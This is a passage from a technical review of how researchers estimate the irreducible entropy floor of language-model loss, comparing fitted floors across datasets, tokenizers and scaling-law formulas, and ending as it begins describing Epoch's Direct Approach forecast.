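Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used an earlier floor estimate for C4, 0.4365 nats per byte, in one of their comparisons. Two models in the table have lower losses, DeepSeek-V3-Base (0.4304) and GLM-4.5-Base (0.4174). Either the estimate was too high or the models had seen some of the test documents in training, which is possible because C4 has been public for years.

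A newer fit supports the first explanation. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues applied the shared-floor method to C4, they got 0.385 nats per byte, with a range of 0.320 to 0.425. The whole range lies below the old estimate, even though the fit included neither GLM-4.5-Base nor DeepSeek-V3-Base. Capping the range at GLM-4.5-Base's loss lowers the top to 0.417. This cap is less reliable than the one for recent text, because memorization could have lowered that loss.

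Comparing losses on the two samples gives a rough check for memorization. If GLM-4.5-Base had memorized much of C4, its loss there should be unusually low relative to its loss on recent text. Its loss is 18% higher on C4 than on recent text, while Qwen2.5-72B's is 21% higher. With Qwen's ratio, GLM-4.5-Base would have a C4 loss of about 0.428, still below the old floor. Memorization may explain part of the gap, and this check would miss any memorization the two models share, but it is more likely that the old floor was too high.

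The old floor had nevertheless seemed to fit the data. With E fixed at 0.4365, a power law matched the losses of ten Pythia models with a typical error of 0.006 nats per byte. The typical error rose to only 0.008 when Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predicted the loss at each size from the losses at the others. So a formula can accurately predict losses within the measured range even if its floor is wrong. The best estimate for recent text could also be too high, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss is only 5% above it.

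### Educational web text with 512 bytes of context

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a separate floor for the small models they trained themselves. These models predict one byte at a time, see at most 512 bytes of context, and were tested on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational quality. By extrapolating the losses of public models under the same conditions, the team estimated this floor at 0.593 bits per byte, about 30% higher than the floor for recent web text. The shorter context probably accounts for part of the difference, but its share can't be determined from these two estimates because the text changed too.

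The upper limit here was 0.638 bits per byte, the loss of Kimi-K2-Base. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had a loss of 0.682, although it had done better than Kimi-K2-Base on recent text. Kimi-K2-Base may make better use of short contexts, or its training data may have included more of FineWeb-Edu, which is public.

The small models' losses alone could not narrow the range for the floor, 0.593 to 0.638 bits per byte. Across 78 combinations of model size and training length, a formula with terms for size and data had a typical error of 0.0193 bits per byte with the floor set to 0.593 and 0.0200 with it set to 0.638. Fitting the floor freely reduced the error only to 0.0191 and did not improve predictions for model sizes left out of the fit.

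## Why the floor changes with dataset and tokenizer

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could fit one floor to several model families because they measured loss per byte. Most other published floors are in nats per token, and each is specific to one dataset and one tokenizer. Two of these floors may differ because of the text, the length of the tokens or how the floor was extrapolated.

### Longer tokens give higher floors

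A floor in nats per token, like any loss per token, is higher when the tokens are longer, even for the same text. The two Chinchilla floors convert to bits per byte as follows.

| Fitted floor (nats per token) | Bits per byte at 4 bytes per token | Bits per byte at 5 bytes per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.69 (original fit) | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| 1.82 (refit) | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The assumed token length affects these floors about three times as much as the correction from 1.69 to 1.82 does. The right length is the average for DeepMind's tokenizer on MassiveText. Scheibner and colleagues measured between 3.59 and 4.79 characters per token for four other models on nine collections of English text, so an average of 5 would be unusually high. DeepMind's vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens is also less than a third the size of OLMo 2's, and smaller vocabularies usually produce shorter tokens. The floors are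 therefore probably closer to 0.61 and 0.66 than to 0.49 and 0.52.

Token length also varies with the text. OLMo 2's tokens average 4.79 characters on C4, 4.03 on narrative passages and 3.93 on poems from Project Gutenberg. If C4 and the poems both had an entropy of 0.60 bits per character, their floors would be 1.99 and 1.63 nats per token. The poems' floor would be 18% lower only because the tokenizer splits them into shorter tokens. A conversion from tokens to bytes should therefore use the average token length for the text on which the loss was measured.

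Token counts can also make losses comparable across models with different vocabularies, provided that the text is the same. *Cerebras-GPT* (Dey, Gosal and colleagues, 2023) converted every model's loss on the Pile, a mixture of 22 sources that include web pages, books, scientific papers and code, to loss per GPT-2 token. For example, if a model's tokenizer splits the test set into 10% fewer tokens than GPT-2's, a loss of 1.70 nats per token becomes 1.53 nats per GPT-2 token.

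### What the conversion leaves out

Measuring loss per byte does not correct for differences in how much text each model sees. A 512-token window holds about 2,050 bytes if tokens average 4 bytes, and 2,560 if they average 5. More context lowers the conditional entropy, so two models with the same window in tokens can have different floors per byte on the same text.

The same text can also be spelled with different tokens. A vocabulary may contain "the" as well as "th" and "e", so a model could produce the word in one step or in two. The tokenizer always uses the same spelling, and the loss counts only the probability of that one. If a model gives the usual spelling a probability of 0.38 and all the others 0.02 together, its loss is 1.40 bits, but its code length for the text, counting every spelling, would be 1.32 bits. The entropy floor does not change, because an ideal predictor would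 learn that the other spellings never occur and give them no probability. The measured loss is still a valid, though slightly loose, upper bound.

The vocabulary also affects how well a model learns. With longer tokens, a model does fewer computations per byte of text. A larger vocabulary takes up more of a small model's parameters and contains more rare tokens, each with few examples to learn from. These effects change the losses of finite models, and so the shape of the curve that researchers extrapolate. Two tokenizers can therefore lead to different fitted floors for the same text, even in bits per byte, although the text's entropy is the same.

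### What raises or lowers a dataset's floor

A dataset's floor is close to the length-weighted average of its parts' floors, so a small amount of unusual text can move it noticeably. The examples below start from prose with a floor of 0.50 bits per byte.

| Addition to the prose | New floor (bits per byte) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the bytes are random characters from a set of 64 | 0.555 | +11% |
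| Every 1,000-byte page contains a random eight-digit number | 0.523 | +5% |
| 10% of the bytes are standard notices at 0.05 bits per byte | 0.455 | −9% |

The random characters could be an encryption key or an image stored as text. Each carries 6 bits, and no model can reduce that. Names differ from random strings because writers repeat them. A surname drawn from 1,000 equally likely ones takes about 10 bits the first time and very few afterwards, so names raise the floor more for short news items than for a novel.

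Duplicates lower the floor. If copies of one page make up a thousandth of a dataset, an ideal predictor needs only about 10 bits for each copy, instead of the hundreds or thousands it would need for a new page. Removing duplicates therefore raises the floor of the remaining text.

Deduplicating the training data can also raise the measured loss. Dey and colleagues tested Pythia models on the Pile's test set, which still contained duplicates. At 12 billion parameters, the model trained on the original Pile had a loss of 1.582, compared with 1.601 for the one trained on a deduplicated version. The gap was about the same at 6.9 billion parameters but only 0.004 at 2.8 billion. The likely reason is that the original training data contained copies of some test documents. The deduplicated models did slightly better on common-sense reasoning tests, so the lower loss did not reflect better general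 ability. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) also found a higher loss on ordinary C4 after training small models on deduplicated C4.

Mixing languages in a dataset has little effect on the floor, because predicting a document only requires identifying its language and then predicting the text. Identifying one of ten languages takes at most 3.3 bits, which is less than 0.001 bits per byte in a 5,000-byte document. The floor depends mainly on the entropy of each language and the unit of measurement. In Takahira and colleagues' compression study, the best-fitting formula gave 3.85 bits per character for Chinese and 1.13 for English. At three bytes per Chinese character, the Chinese figure is about 1.28 bits per byte, only 13% more than for English.

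Filtering can move the floor in either direction, because it may remove random strings and spam as well as duplicates and standard notices.

### Six datasets with one tokenizer

The clearest evidence that the floor differs between datasets comes from an experiment that kept everything else the same. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) trained 88 models, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on each of six datasets, all with the Llama 2 tokenizer and a context of 512 tokens. It then fitted the losses with the Chinchilla formula and with Kaplan's joint formula plus a floor.

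| Dataset | Main content | Floor, Chinchilla formula (nats per token) | Floor, Kaplan formula plus constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Web pages | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| SlimPajama | A cleaned and deduplicated mixture | 2.01 | 1.97 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| SmolLM Corpus | A mixture for training small models | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| ProofPile 2 | Mathematical text | 1.33 | 1.32 |
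| StarCoder | Computer code | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The two formulas never differ by more than 0.04 nats, whereas the datasets differ by up to 1.3. Some of the difference between datasets could come from token length. But FineWeb's tokens would have to be 2.5 times as long as StarCoder's for the two datasets to have the same floor per byte, so code probably has a lower floor.

The floor is 7% to 9% lower for FineWeb-Edu, whose pages were selected for educational quality, than for FineWeb. The two datasets contain different kinds of text, so the lower floor would not give a model trained on FineWeb-Edu a lower loss on ordinary web pages.

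### Predicting one loss from another

Brandfonbrener and colleagues also looked for a rule that connects losses on different datasets. They paired models of the same size that had trained on the same number of tokens from two datasets. If the losses are L₀ and L₁ and the floors are E₀ and E₁, the pairs follow

L₁ − E₁ ≈ K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ

From FineWeb-Edu to StarCoder, K is 0.63 and κ is 1.10. A FineWeb-Edu loss of 2.97 is 1.00 above its floor of 1.97, so the matching loss on StarCoder is its floor of 0.85 plus 0.63, or 1.48. If a larger model halves the distance to the floor on FineWeb-Edu, the StarCoder loss falls to 0.85 + 0.63 × 0.50^1.10, or 1.14. From FineWeb-Edu to FineWeb, K is 1.01 and κ is 1.00, so the two losses fall by almost the same amount, and nearly all of the gap between them is the difference in floors.

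Across all pairs of datasets, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13 and K from 0.55 to 1.72. The curves also gave good predictions for models with 3.3 billion parameters, which took about 20 times the compute of the largest runs in the fit. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed a similar pattern in 2020 when they tested their models on Wikipedia and books, but assumed a straight line.

The rule cannot be used to calculate one dataset's floor from another's, because E₁ is a separate constant. Brandfonbrener and colleagues took both floors from independent scaling-law fits. When they had only eight runs on the new dataset, they fitted its floor along with K and κ. This predicted the losses of all 88 runs almost as well as a scaling law fitted to all of them, with an average R² (the share of variation explained) of at least 0.986 on every dataset. A scaling law fitted to the eight runs alone did worse, with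 an R² as low as 0.45. Even so, they call the floor a "fundamentally difficult quantity to estimate" and suspect that errors in it often explain why their predictions fail.

They also tested models on text unlike their training data, and the results show that a fitted constant can exceed the text's entropy even with unlimited training. They measured the loss on the correct endings in HellaSwag, a test in which a model chooses the right ending for a passage, and fitted a separate constant for each training dataset. The constant was 2.08 for models trained on FineWeb, 2.39 for ProofPile 2 and 2.48 for StarCoder. The endings have the same entropy in all three cases, so if the fits are right, at least 0.40 of StarCoder's 2.48 is divergence that more code would never remove.

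This could also raise the estimate of the shared floor for recent web text, since the models used to estimate it had trained on older and differently filtered data. That mismatch is much smaller than the one between code and everyday English.

### Fitted floors for C4, the Pile and code

Muennighoff and colleagues fitted a scaling law for C4 to 54 of Hoffmann and colleagues' runs on that dataset. They gave the size and data terms the same exponent because Hoffmann and colleagues had found that, on C4, model size and data should grow equally. The fitted exponent is 0.353, and the floor is 1.87 nats per token. For Gopher's compute, the fit recommends 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens, close to Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate of 73 billion and 1.3 trillion. That agreement supports the balance between the two terms but not the value of the floor, because the recommendation does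 not depend on the floor.

The C4 floor of 1.87 is only 0.05 nats above the corrected Chinchilla floor of 1.82, which has a standard error of 0.03, so the two fits do not show that C4 is less predictable than MassiveText. Muennighoff and colleagues then kept 1.87 fixed in a study of their own models, which used GPT-2's tokenizer. The DeepMind runs behind that value presumably used DeepMind's tokenizer, in which case the constant is in a slightly different unit from the losses they fitted with it.

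"Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" gives a formula for how far a model's loss can fall when its training data is finite and must be repeated. In this formula, each repetition of a text adds less than the last, and endless repetition is worth no more than about 16 times the original amount of new text. Adding parameters also eventually stops helping. With 178 billion unique tokens, the lowest loss the formula allows is 2.01 nats per token, even with unlimited compute, which is 0.14 above its entropy floor of 1.87.

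For the Pile, Dey and colleagues fitted the loss against compute C in operations:

L(C) = (C / 5.984 × 10²²)^(−0.0737) + 0.5066

The Pile formula's floor of 0.51 nats per GPT-2 token is less than a third of the C4 floor, mainly because the formula's exponent is so small. When compute is split optimally between model size and data, the reducible loss in the C4 fit shrinks as C^(−0.176), more than twice as fast on logarithmic axes as in the Pile formula. As in the Chinchilla fits, a slower decline goes with a lower floor. By the Pile formula, getting within 0.1 nats of the floor would take about 2 × 10³⁶ operations, or 100 trillion times the compute of the largest model.

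The Cerebras-GPT results give little reason to trust an extrapolation that long. The main series has only seven models, with 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and the loss does not flatten among the largest. Between the models with 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, compute rose by a factor of 5.7 and the loss fell by 0.130. Between 6.7 and 13 billion, compute rose by a factor of only 3.7, yet the loss fell by 0.132. Dey and colleagues also report substantial variation around the trend. A similar formula fitted to the smaller models predicted the largest one's loss to within 0.5%, but that extrapolation was much shorter.

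*Scaling Laws for Code* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on public code and tested them on a company's internal code. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.2193. The paper does not state the unit of its loss, so this number can't be converted to bits per byte or compared with StarCoder's 0.86.

Three larger runs suggest that 0.2193 is too high. The formula predicted losses of 0.266, 0.262 and 0.263, but the measured losses were 0.257, 0.254 and 0.259. These errors are only 2% to 3% of the loss, but for two of the three models, the measured distance from the floor was about 20% smaller than predicted.

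A more flexible formula fitted the same 117 runs slightly better and gave a floor of almost exactly zero. Luo and colleagues defend this result by pointing out that nearly every long string of tokens in a finite dataset occurs only once, so the preceding tokens fully determine the next one. But that is also true of a long record of coin tosses, and it doesn't help a model predict code it has never seen.

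They also found lower losses for code than for natural language at most model and data sizes, and attributed this to code's strict syntax, standard templates and common idioms. The lower losses are consistent with the low StarCoder floor, although they were measured on separate test sets for code and natural language.

### The estimates in a common unit

The table gives the main estimates in bits per character or byte. For floors in nats per token with no published token length, the ranges are based on an assumed 4 to 5 bytes per token for prose and 3 to 5 for the Pile and StarCoder. These ranges do not include the uncertainty of the fits. Rows are directly comparable only if they have the same entry in the last column, and even then the contexts may differ.

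| Estimate | Bits | Text | Alphabet | Context | Method | Comparable group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon | 0.6–1.3 | A biography | 27 symbols | 100 letters | Guessing, two bounds | 27-symbol English |
| Cover and King, pooled | 1.25–1.34 | The same biography | 27 symbols | Preceding passage | Betting | 27-symbol English |
| Teahan and Cleary | 1.46 | The same biography | 27 symbols | 5 characters | Compression with a trained model | 27-symbol English |
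| Ren and colleagues | 1.22–1.41 | News sentences | 27 symbols | Extrapolated from 70 characters | Guessing | 27-symbol English |
| Lavreniuk and colleagues | 1.20 | Ukrainian news | Ukrainian letters | 70 characters or more | Guessing, best sessions | None |
| Brown and colleagues | 1.75 | American prose | 95 characters | Two words | Trained word model | Edited prose |
| Takahira and colleagues | 1.06–1.32 | *Wall Street Journal* | All characters | Extrapolated | Compression | Edited prose |
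| cmix-neif 2.0 | 0.71 | Wikipedia with markup | Bytes | Earlier part of the file | Compression, program included | None |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.57 | WebText2 | All characters | 1,024 tokens | Crossing of two trends | Web text |
| De Giuli | 0.71–0.84 | C4, long pages | 93 characters | Extrapolated | Theory fitted to model losses | Web text |
| Chinchilla, original | 0.49–0.61 | MassiveText | Bytes | Fixed window | Scaling law | Web and books |
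| Chinchilla, refit | 0.52–0.66 | MassiveText | Bytes | Fixed window | Scaling law | Web and books |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 0.54–0.67 | C4 | Bytes | Fixed window | Scaling law | Web text |
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues | 0.62–0.78 | FineWeb | Bytes | 512 tokens | Scaling law | Web text |
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues | 0.58–0.72 | FineWeb-Edu | Bytes | 512 tokens | Scaling law | Educational web text |
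| Brandfonbrener and colleagues | 0.25–0.41 | StarCoder | Bytes | 512 tokens | Scaling law | None |
| Dey and colleagues | 0.15–0.24 | The Pile | Bytes | 2,048 tokens | Scaling law in compute | None |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | 0.46–0.60 | C4 | Bytes | Up to about 1,000 tokens | Shared floor | Web text |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | 0.59–0.64 | FineWeb-Edu | Bytes | 512 bytes | Extrapolation and measured loss | Educational web text |
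| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | 0.38–0.48 | Web pages of 2026 | Bytes | About 540 tokens on average | Shared floor | Web text |

Text in Shannon's 27-symbol alphabet is easier to predict than raw bytes. Teahan and Cleary gained 10% from the smaller alphabet, which suggests that Shannon's upper bound of 1.3 bits would be about 1.4 for ordinary printed text. The 2026 floor of 0.46 is for a different kind of text, and unlike Shannon's bound, it hasn't been reached by actual prediction, so the gap between the two doesn't measure progress in prediction.

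For the web rows, measured losses allow a stricter test, because a floor must be lower than any model's loss on the same text. GLM-4.5-Base has a loss of 0.60 bits per byte on C4. Muennighoff and colleagues' floor of 1.87 nats per token is lower than that only if DeepMind's tokenizer averages more than 4.5 bytes per token on C4. On FineWeb-Edu, the lowest measured loss is Kimi-K2-Base's 0.64 bits per byte, with at most 512 bytes of context. The fitted floor of 2.00 nats per token is lower than that only if Llama 2's tokenizer also averages more than 4.5 bytes per token.

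Both averages are possible but high for vocabularies of this size. The fitted floors are therefore probably at or above losses that models have already reached, unless the two large models had memorized much of the test text. Both floors came from much smaller models, and a curve fitted to small models can flatten too early.

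## Why the floor changes with the formula and the runs fitted

Fitted floors can differ widely even when the text, tokenizer and training runs are the same, because very different extrapolations can match the same measured losses. Luo and colleagues' floors for code, for example, are 0.22 and almost zero.

### Three floors for the same five models

Suppose a developer trains five models with 100 million to 1.6 billion parameters on the same amount of data. The three formulas below use invented constants, and n is the number of parameters in hundreds of millions.

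High floor: L = 2.00 + 1.00/n^0.30

Low floor: L = 1.60 + 1.39/n^0.188

No floor: L = 2.98/n^0.076

| Parameters | High floor | Low floor | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.00 | 3.74 | 3.55 |
| 100 million | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.98 |
| 200 million | 2.81 | 2.82 | 2.83 |
| 400 million | 2.66 | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| 800 million | 2.54 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| 1.6 billion | 2.44 | 2.43 | 2.41 |
| 10 billion | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.10 |
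| 1 trillion | 2.06 | 1.85 | 1.48 |
| Unlimited | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0 |

For the five trained models, the first two formulas differ by only about 0.01 nats, and the third is within about 0.02 of the first. Kaplan and colleagues estimated chance variation of about 0.02, so one run at each size isn't enough to distinguish a floor of 2.00 from one of 1.60, and is barely enough to rule out a floor of zero.

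A little calculus shows where the difficulty lies. If we plot the loss against the natural logarithm of N, a curve of the form E + A/N^α has a slope of −α(L − E) and a curvature (the rate at which the slope changes) of α²(L − E). Combining the two gives

E = L − slope²/curvature

At 400 million parameters, the high-floor and low-floor curves have nearly the same loss and nearly the same slope, −0.198 and −0.201. Their curvatures are 0.059 and 0.038, and this difference accounts for almost all of the 0.4-nat gap between their floors. Curvature is the hardest of the three quantities to measure, because it is a difference between slopes, which are differences between noisy losses.

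Further runs could separate the curves. A model with 10 billion parameters would have a loss of 2.25 under one formula and 2.18 under the other, although refitting the remaining constants would narrow this gap. A model with 10 million parameters would separate them by 0.25 nats and take a tiny fraction of the compute, but only if such a small model follows the same formula as the large ones, which is doubtful. The developer could also repeat each of the five runs about ten times and average the results, which would reduce chance variation enough to tell these two curves apart. In real fits, the problem is worse because the formula usually also has a data term.

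### Leaving the constant out, or letting it vary

Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the losses of six Pythia models with and without the constant. Without it, the exponent was only about half as large and the mean squared error was almost ten times as high. Adding a constant improves any fit, but if the errors were only random, it would reduce the mean squared error for six models by about a quarter on average. The Pythia losses therefore probably do bend. Barkeshli and colleagues expect that the exponent of 0.070 Henighan and colleagues fitted to the GPT-3 models is too small for the same reason.

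The high-floor and low-floor curves above both bend, so a bend does not show where a curve will level off. But measured losses can rule out some shapes. In another experiment, Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential curves, which flatten much sooner. For small models trained on educational web text, the exponential's mean squared error was 11 times the power law's when they varied model size and 53 times when they varied the amount of data.

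They also refitted the reconstructed Chinchilla runs with a separate curve for each model size:

L = E_N + B_N/D^(β_N)

Here all three constants can change with the model size N. The mean squared error was 0.0000776, compared with 0.000477 for the joint Chinchilla formula, so the typical errors were about 0.009 and 0.022 nats. Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge that a better fit is unsurprising with so many more constants. An error of 0.009 nats is also close to the precision of the reconstructed losses, so the separate curves may be fitting some noise.

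Even so, most of the fitted data exponents lay between 0.3 and 0.6. If the exponent varies with model size, estimating the floor takes two extrapolations. The first estimates the limit for each model size with unlimited data, E_N, and the second estimates the value that these limits approach as models grow. The Chinchilla data has too few runs with the same number of tokens to fit a separate curve in model size for each token count.

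### What a fitted floor includes besides entropy

In simple cases, the constant equals the entropy. Suppose a program learns the probabilities of a fair die by counting D throws. Its expected loss is about ln 6 + 5/(2D) nats, according to a general formula that Barkeshli and colleagues derive. After 100 throws, the expected loss is 0.025 nats above the entropy of 1.79, and the gap shrinks to zero as the throws continue. The loss approaches the entropy because the program can represent the true probabilities and learns from every throw, but nobody can guarantee either condition for a Transformer trained on text.

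The difference can be large. In one experiment, they trained two-layer Transformers with 100 tokens of context on FineWeb-Edu, and the Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 2.802 nats per token, or 0.81 to 1.01 bits per byte at 4 to 5 bytes per token. Yet Kimi-K2-Base had a loss of 0.64 bits per byte on FineWeb-Edu with at most 512 bytes of context, about the length of 100 tokens. Unless Kimi-K2-Base had memorized much of the test text, at least a fifth of the floor from the two-layer models is not entropy.

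The short context does raise the entropy itself, so the two-layer floor would be a poor guide to longer contexts even without this excess.

The architecture also adds to the constant. Extrapolating to infinitely many parameters here means making a two-layer model infinitely wide, but it would still have only two layers. Barkeshli and colleagues varied the complexity of the training text by using models with one, two and four layers to generate artificial text. Two-layer models gave nearly identical results on the text from the two-layer and four-layer generators. The researchers suggest that a two-layer model may be unable to tell the two kinds of text apart. If so, any extra regularity in the four-layer text would remain in the constant, however wide the two-layer model became.

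Imperfect training also raises the fitted floor. Settings that add 0.02 nats to every loss raise the floor by 0.02, but an error in the largest model alone raises it more. In the high-floor example, if we fit only the models with 100 million, 400 million and 1.6 billion parameters, a loss 0.02 too high for the largest raises the fitted floor from 2.00 to 2.15. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that perfect tuning at every size might remove the power law in model size, because small models are often limited by what they learn in training rather than by what they could represent.

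All their models also saw each piece of training text only once. A model might learn more from the same tokens with more passes, which Barkeshli and colleagues think could increase the data exponent. If researchers vary only model size, the constant includes whatever the models failed to learn from a single pass over the data. If they fit size and data jointly, training for a single pass affects the shape of the data term and therefore the floor they extrapolate from it.

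Barkeshli and colleagues took the smallest constant from any fit that varied only model size or only data as a rough proxy for the entropy of FineWeb-Edu. It was 3.18 nats per token, higher than the floor of 2.80 from the joint fit. A constant from a fit that varies only one quantity tends to be too high because it still includes the loss due to the quantity they held fixed.

### The Chinchilla and Farseer forms

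The Farseer law, the more flexible formula that Luo and colleagues fitted to code, has the form

L = f(N) + g(N)/D^h(N)

where f(N) is the loss of a model with N parameters and unlimited data. The data exponent h(N) can change with model size, as the separate fits to the Chinchilla data suggest it should. Each of the three functions has three constants of its own, so the formula has nine constants instead of five.

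| | Chinchilla form | Farseer form |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on the 117 fitted runs | 1.03% | 0.82% |
| Errors on three larger runs | 3.5%, 3.4%, 1.7% | 0.9%, 0.1%, 1.0% |
| Floor | 0.2193 | 0.0000008 |

The Farseer form clearly predicts the three larger runs better, and those runs used roughly twice the compute of the largest fitted run. This is good evidence for its shape just beyond the fitted range, but the floor is much further beyond that range.

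The Farseer form does not force the floor to be zero. Its first term is

f(N) = exp(s × N^q + S)

which levels off at e^S, a positive number, if q is negative. In Luo and colleagues' fit, q was 0.239 and s was −0.0047, so f(N) keeps falling. It is about 0.18 at 3.2 billion parameters, 0.06 at 100 billion and 0.01 at a trillion. The near-zero floor therefore depends on two constants that they estimated from models with at most 3.8 billion parameters.

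The floor lies far outside the fitted range, and the fitted formula gives absurd results for other cases that are also far outside it. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on only a million tokens, it predicts a loss of about 0.085. That is a third of the loss of the best of the three larger runs, which used 341 billion tokens. This happens because the fitted h(N) shrinks towards zero as models grow, so the loss of a very large model hardly depends on its training data. According to the formula, an infinitely large model would predict unseen code almost perfectly after training on a single token.

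*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026), a theoretical preprint, derives another formula, in which the loss is a floor plus the larger of a size term and a data term, rather than their sum. If the terms for a run are 0.30 and 0.10, its loss is 0.40 above the floor under the Chinchilla formula and 0.30 above it under Majumdar's. The two formulas can therefore give different floors for the same losses, especially when many of the runs have far too much or too little data for their size. Majumdar's floor is the entropy of the output given the input, and it falls when the input includes more of the relevant information.

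### Does a unique prefix make the next token certain?

Luo and colleagues defend the near-zero floor by pointing out that a long prefix, such as one of 4,095 tokens, almost never occurs twice, even in trillions of tokens. Each prefix has only one recorded continuation, so the entropy calculated from the recorded frequencies is zero. They conclude that a formula with a floor at or near zero may suit models with long contexts better, but accept that the entropy rate may be positive for an idealized source that produces unlimited text.

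A single observation can't show how many continuations were possible. Suppose a programmer chooses among eight equally likely variable names after a certain prefix, so the entropy of the choice is 3 bits. If the dataset contains the prefix once, the observed frequencies give an entropy of 0 bits, however many names were possible. If it contains the prefix twice, the two names differ seven times out of eight, and the average estimate is 0.875 bits. The average comes close to 3 bits only with many occurrences.

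The argument also concerns the training data, but Luo and colleagues measured loss on separate code. A model that assigned probability one to the only recorded continuation of each prefix would have zero loss on the training data, but infinite loss on new code as soon as a programmer chose differently. The expected loss on new code cannot fall below the entropy of programmers' choices, and that entropy is no lower when a prefix appears only once in the training data.

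Majumdar points out that programs with different variable names, formatting or algorithms can meet the same specification, so the entropy of the token sequence is positive even when the specification fully determines what the program must do. Much of this uncertainty disappears once a model has part of the file as context and can infer the author's habits, but some probably remains.

A zero limit could still be right for another reason. Hilberg's hypothesis, for example, implies an entropy rate of zero, but it depends on structure in the text that helps a reader predict new passages. It also requires unlimited context, whereas Luo and colleagues' formula goes to zero with the context length fixed.

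### Six runs for three constants

Weak evidence for a floor doesn't always undermine the research that uses it. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, measured the harm from repeating documents in training data. They wanted to express this harm as wasted compute, so they needed a curve for the loss of models trained without deliberate repetition. They fitted one to six models with 34 million to 344 million parameters:

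L(C) = 2.365 + 6.647 × 10⁵/C^0.317

The curve matches all six losses to within about 0.015 nats, but Chudnovsky and colleagues describe six points as "at the boundary of identifiability" for a formula with three constants.

Floors from about 2.27 to 2.47 nats fit the six runs almost equally well, even if the formula has the right shape. If we move the published floor 0.1 nats up or down and adjust the other two constants, the new curve stays within about 0.015 nats of the published curve at all six model sizes.

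The study's main result is much less sensitive. In the worst case, repeated documents made the largest model perform like one trained with about a third less compute. Moving the floor up or down by 0.1 nats changes this estimate by only a few percentage points, because the exponent changes with the floor and the comparison stays close to the measured losses. Chudnovsky and colleagues also say that the result holds when they leave out any one of the six runs. They add that results for smaller models are more uncertain because those models are closer to the floor, but this seems to be a mistake, since their formula puts the smallest model 2.4 nats above the floor and the largest only 0.56.

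Their floor is also higher than an earlier estimate for a version of the same dataset. The table again assumes 4 to 5 bytes per token.

| Models | Context | Floor for FineWeb-Edu (nats per token) | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandfonbrener and colleagues, up to 1.7 billion parameters | 512 tokens | 2.00 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Chudnovsky and colleagues, up to 344 million parameters | 2,048 tokens | 2.37 | 0.68–0.85 |
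| Barkeshli and colleagues, two layers | 100 tokens | 2.80 | 0.81–1.01 |

Chudnovsky and colleagues' models had four times as much context as Brandfonbrener and colleagues', which should have lowered the floor. Longer tokens and removing duplicates may explain part of the increase. But their floor would be below Kimi-K2-Base's measured loss of 0.64 bits per byte only if their tokens averaged more than 5.3 bytes, which is unlikely. A more plausible explanation for much of the gap is that the curve flattens early for very small models.

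### Reporting a floor

Researchers who publish a floor should state the text, the context length and the average number of bytes per token on that text, so that others can convert it. Stating how far the best run is above the floor also helps, because it shows how far the fit extrapolates. This gap, the reducible loss, is about 19% of the total loss for the largest of Chudnovsky and colleagues' six models, and less than 1% for the billion-parameter model in Henighan and colleagues' fit for the smallest images.

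A range of floors is more informative than a single value. Profiling, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used for their shared floor, shows which other values fit nearly as well under the same formula. Fitting a second formula gives some idea of how much the floor depends on the choice of formula. Trying many starting values helps detect numerical failures like the one in the original Chinchilla fit, and Barkeshli and colleagues used 40 for each of their single-variable fits.

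Barkeshli and colleagues found that the constants in nearly all their fits changed with the range of runs they included, even for the Chinchilla data. Their bootstrap intervals do not cover this source of error, although they write that in principle such intervals should. The choice of runs therefore needs a separate check. A basic one is to leave out the smallest models, then the runs with the least data, and report the floor from each fit.

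Researchers should also compare a floor with measured losses on the same text, using only models that have not seen it. Chudnovsky and colleagues cite a finding that even one copy of a test set in the training data can push a model's loss below the floor for models trained without it.

Researchers could also test their fitting methods on text whose entropy they can measure. For the artificial text described above, Barkeshli and colleagues took the smallest fitted constant as their entropy estimate, which gave 4.04 nats per token for the one-layer generator and 3.81 for the two-layer generator. They considered it infeasible to calculate the true values, because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length. But the true values can be estimated from a large sample, because the generator gives the probability of every token it produces and the average of −log p converges to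 the true entropy. Comparing that average with the fitted constant would show how much of the constant is entropy and how much comes from the models and the fit.

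## Epoch's Direct Approach: a forecast built on distance from the floor

Some forecasters have used a fitted floor to estimate when AI will match human performance. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), both at Epoch AI, proposed one such method, the Direct Approach, in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. It estimates how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. An influential 2020 forecast had estimated this by comparing AI with biological systems such as the human brain, but its estimates spanned over 20 orders of magnitude. The Direct Approach starts from the Chinchilla scaling law instead.

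Barnett and Besiroglu set the target loss slightly above the entropy of human text, at the point where a judge could no longer tell the model's writing from a person's over a useful length of text. A model whose loss equaled the entropy would write exactly as people do, but in the Chinchilla formula, the loss reaches that floor only when model size and data are infinite, which would take infinite compute.

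### Evidence per token

Suppose a judge has to decide whether a person or a model wrote a text. If people would write the next token 30% of the time and the model 25% of the time, that token favors a human author by a factor of 1.2, which is ln 1.2, or about 0.18 nats of evidence. Other tokens favor the model. Over a long human text, the average evidence per token is the KL divergence of the model from human writing, which equals the model's reducible loss.

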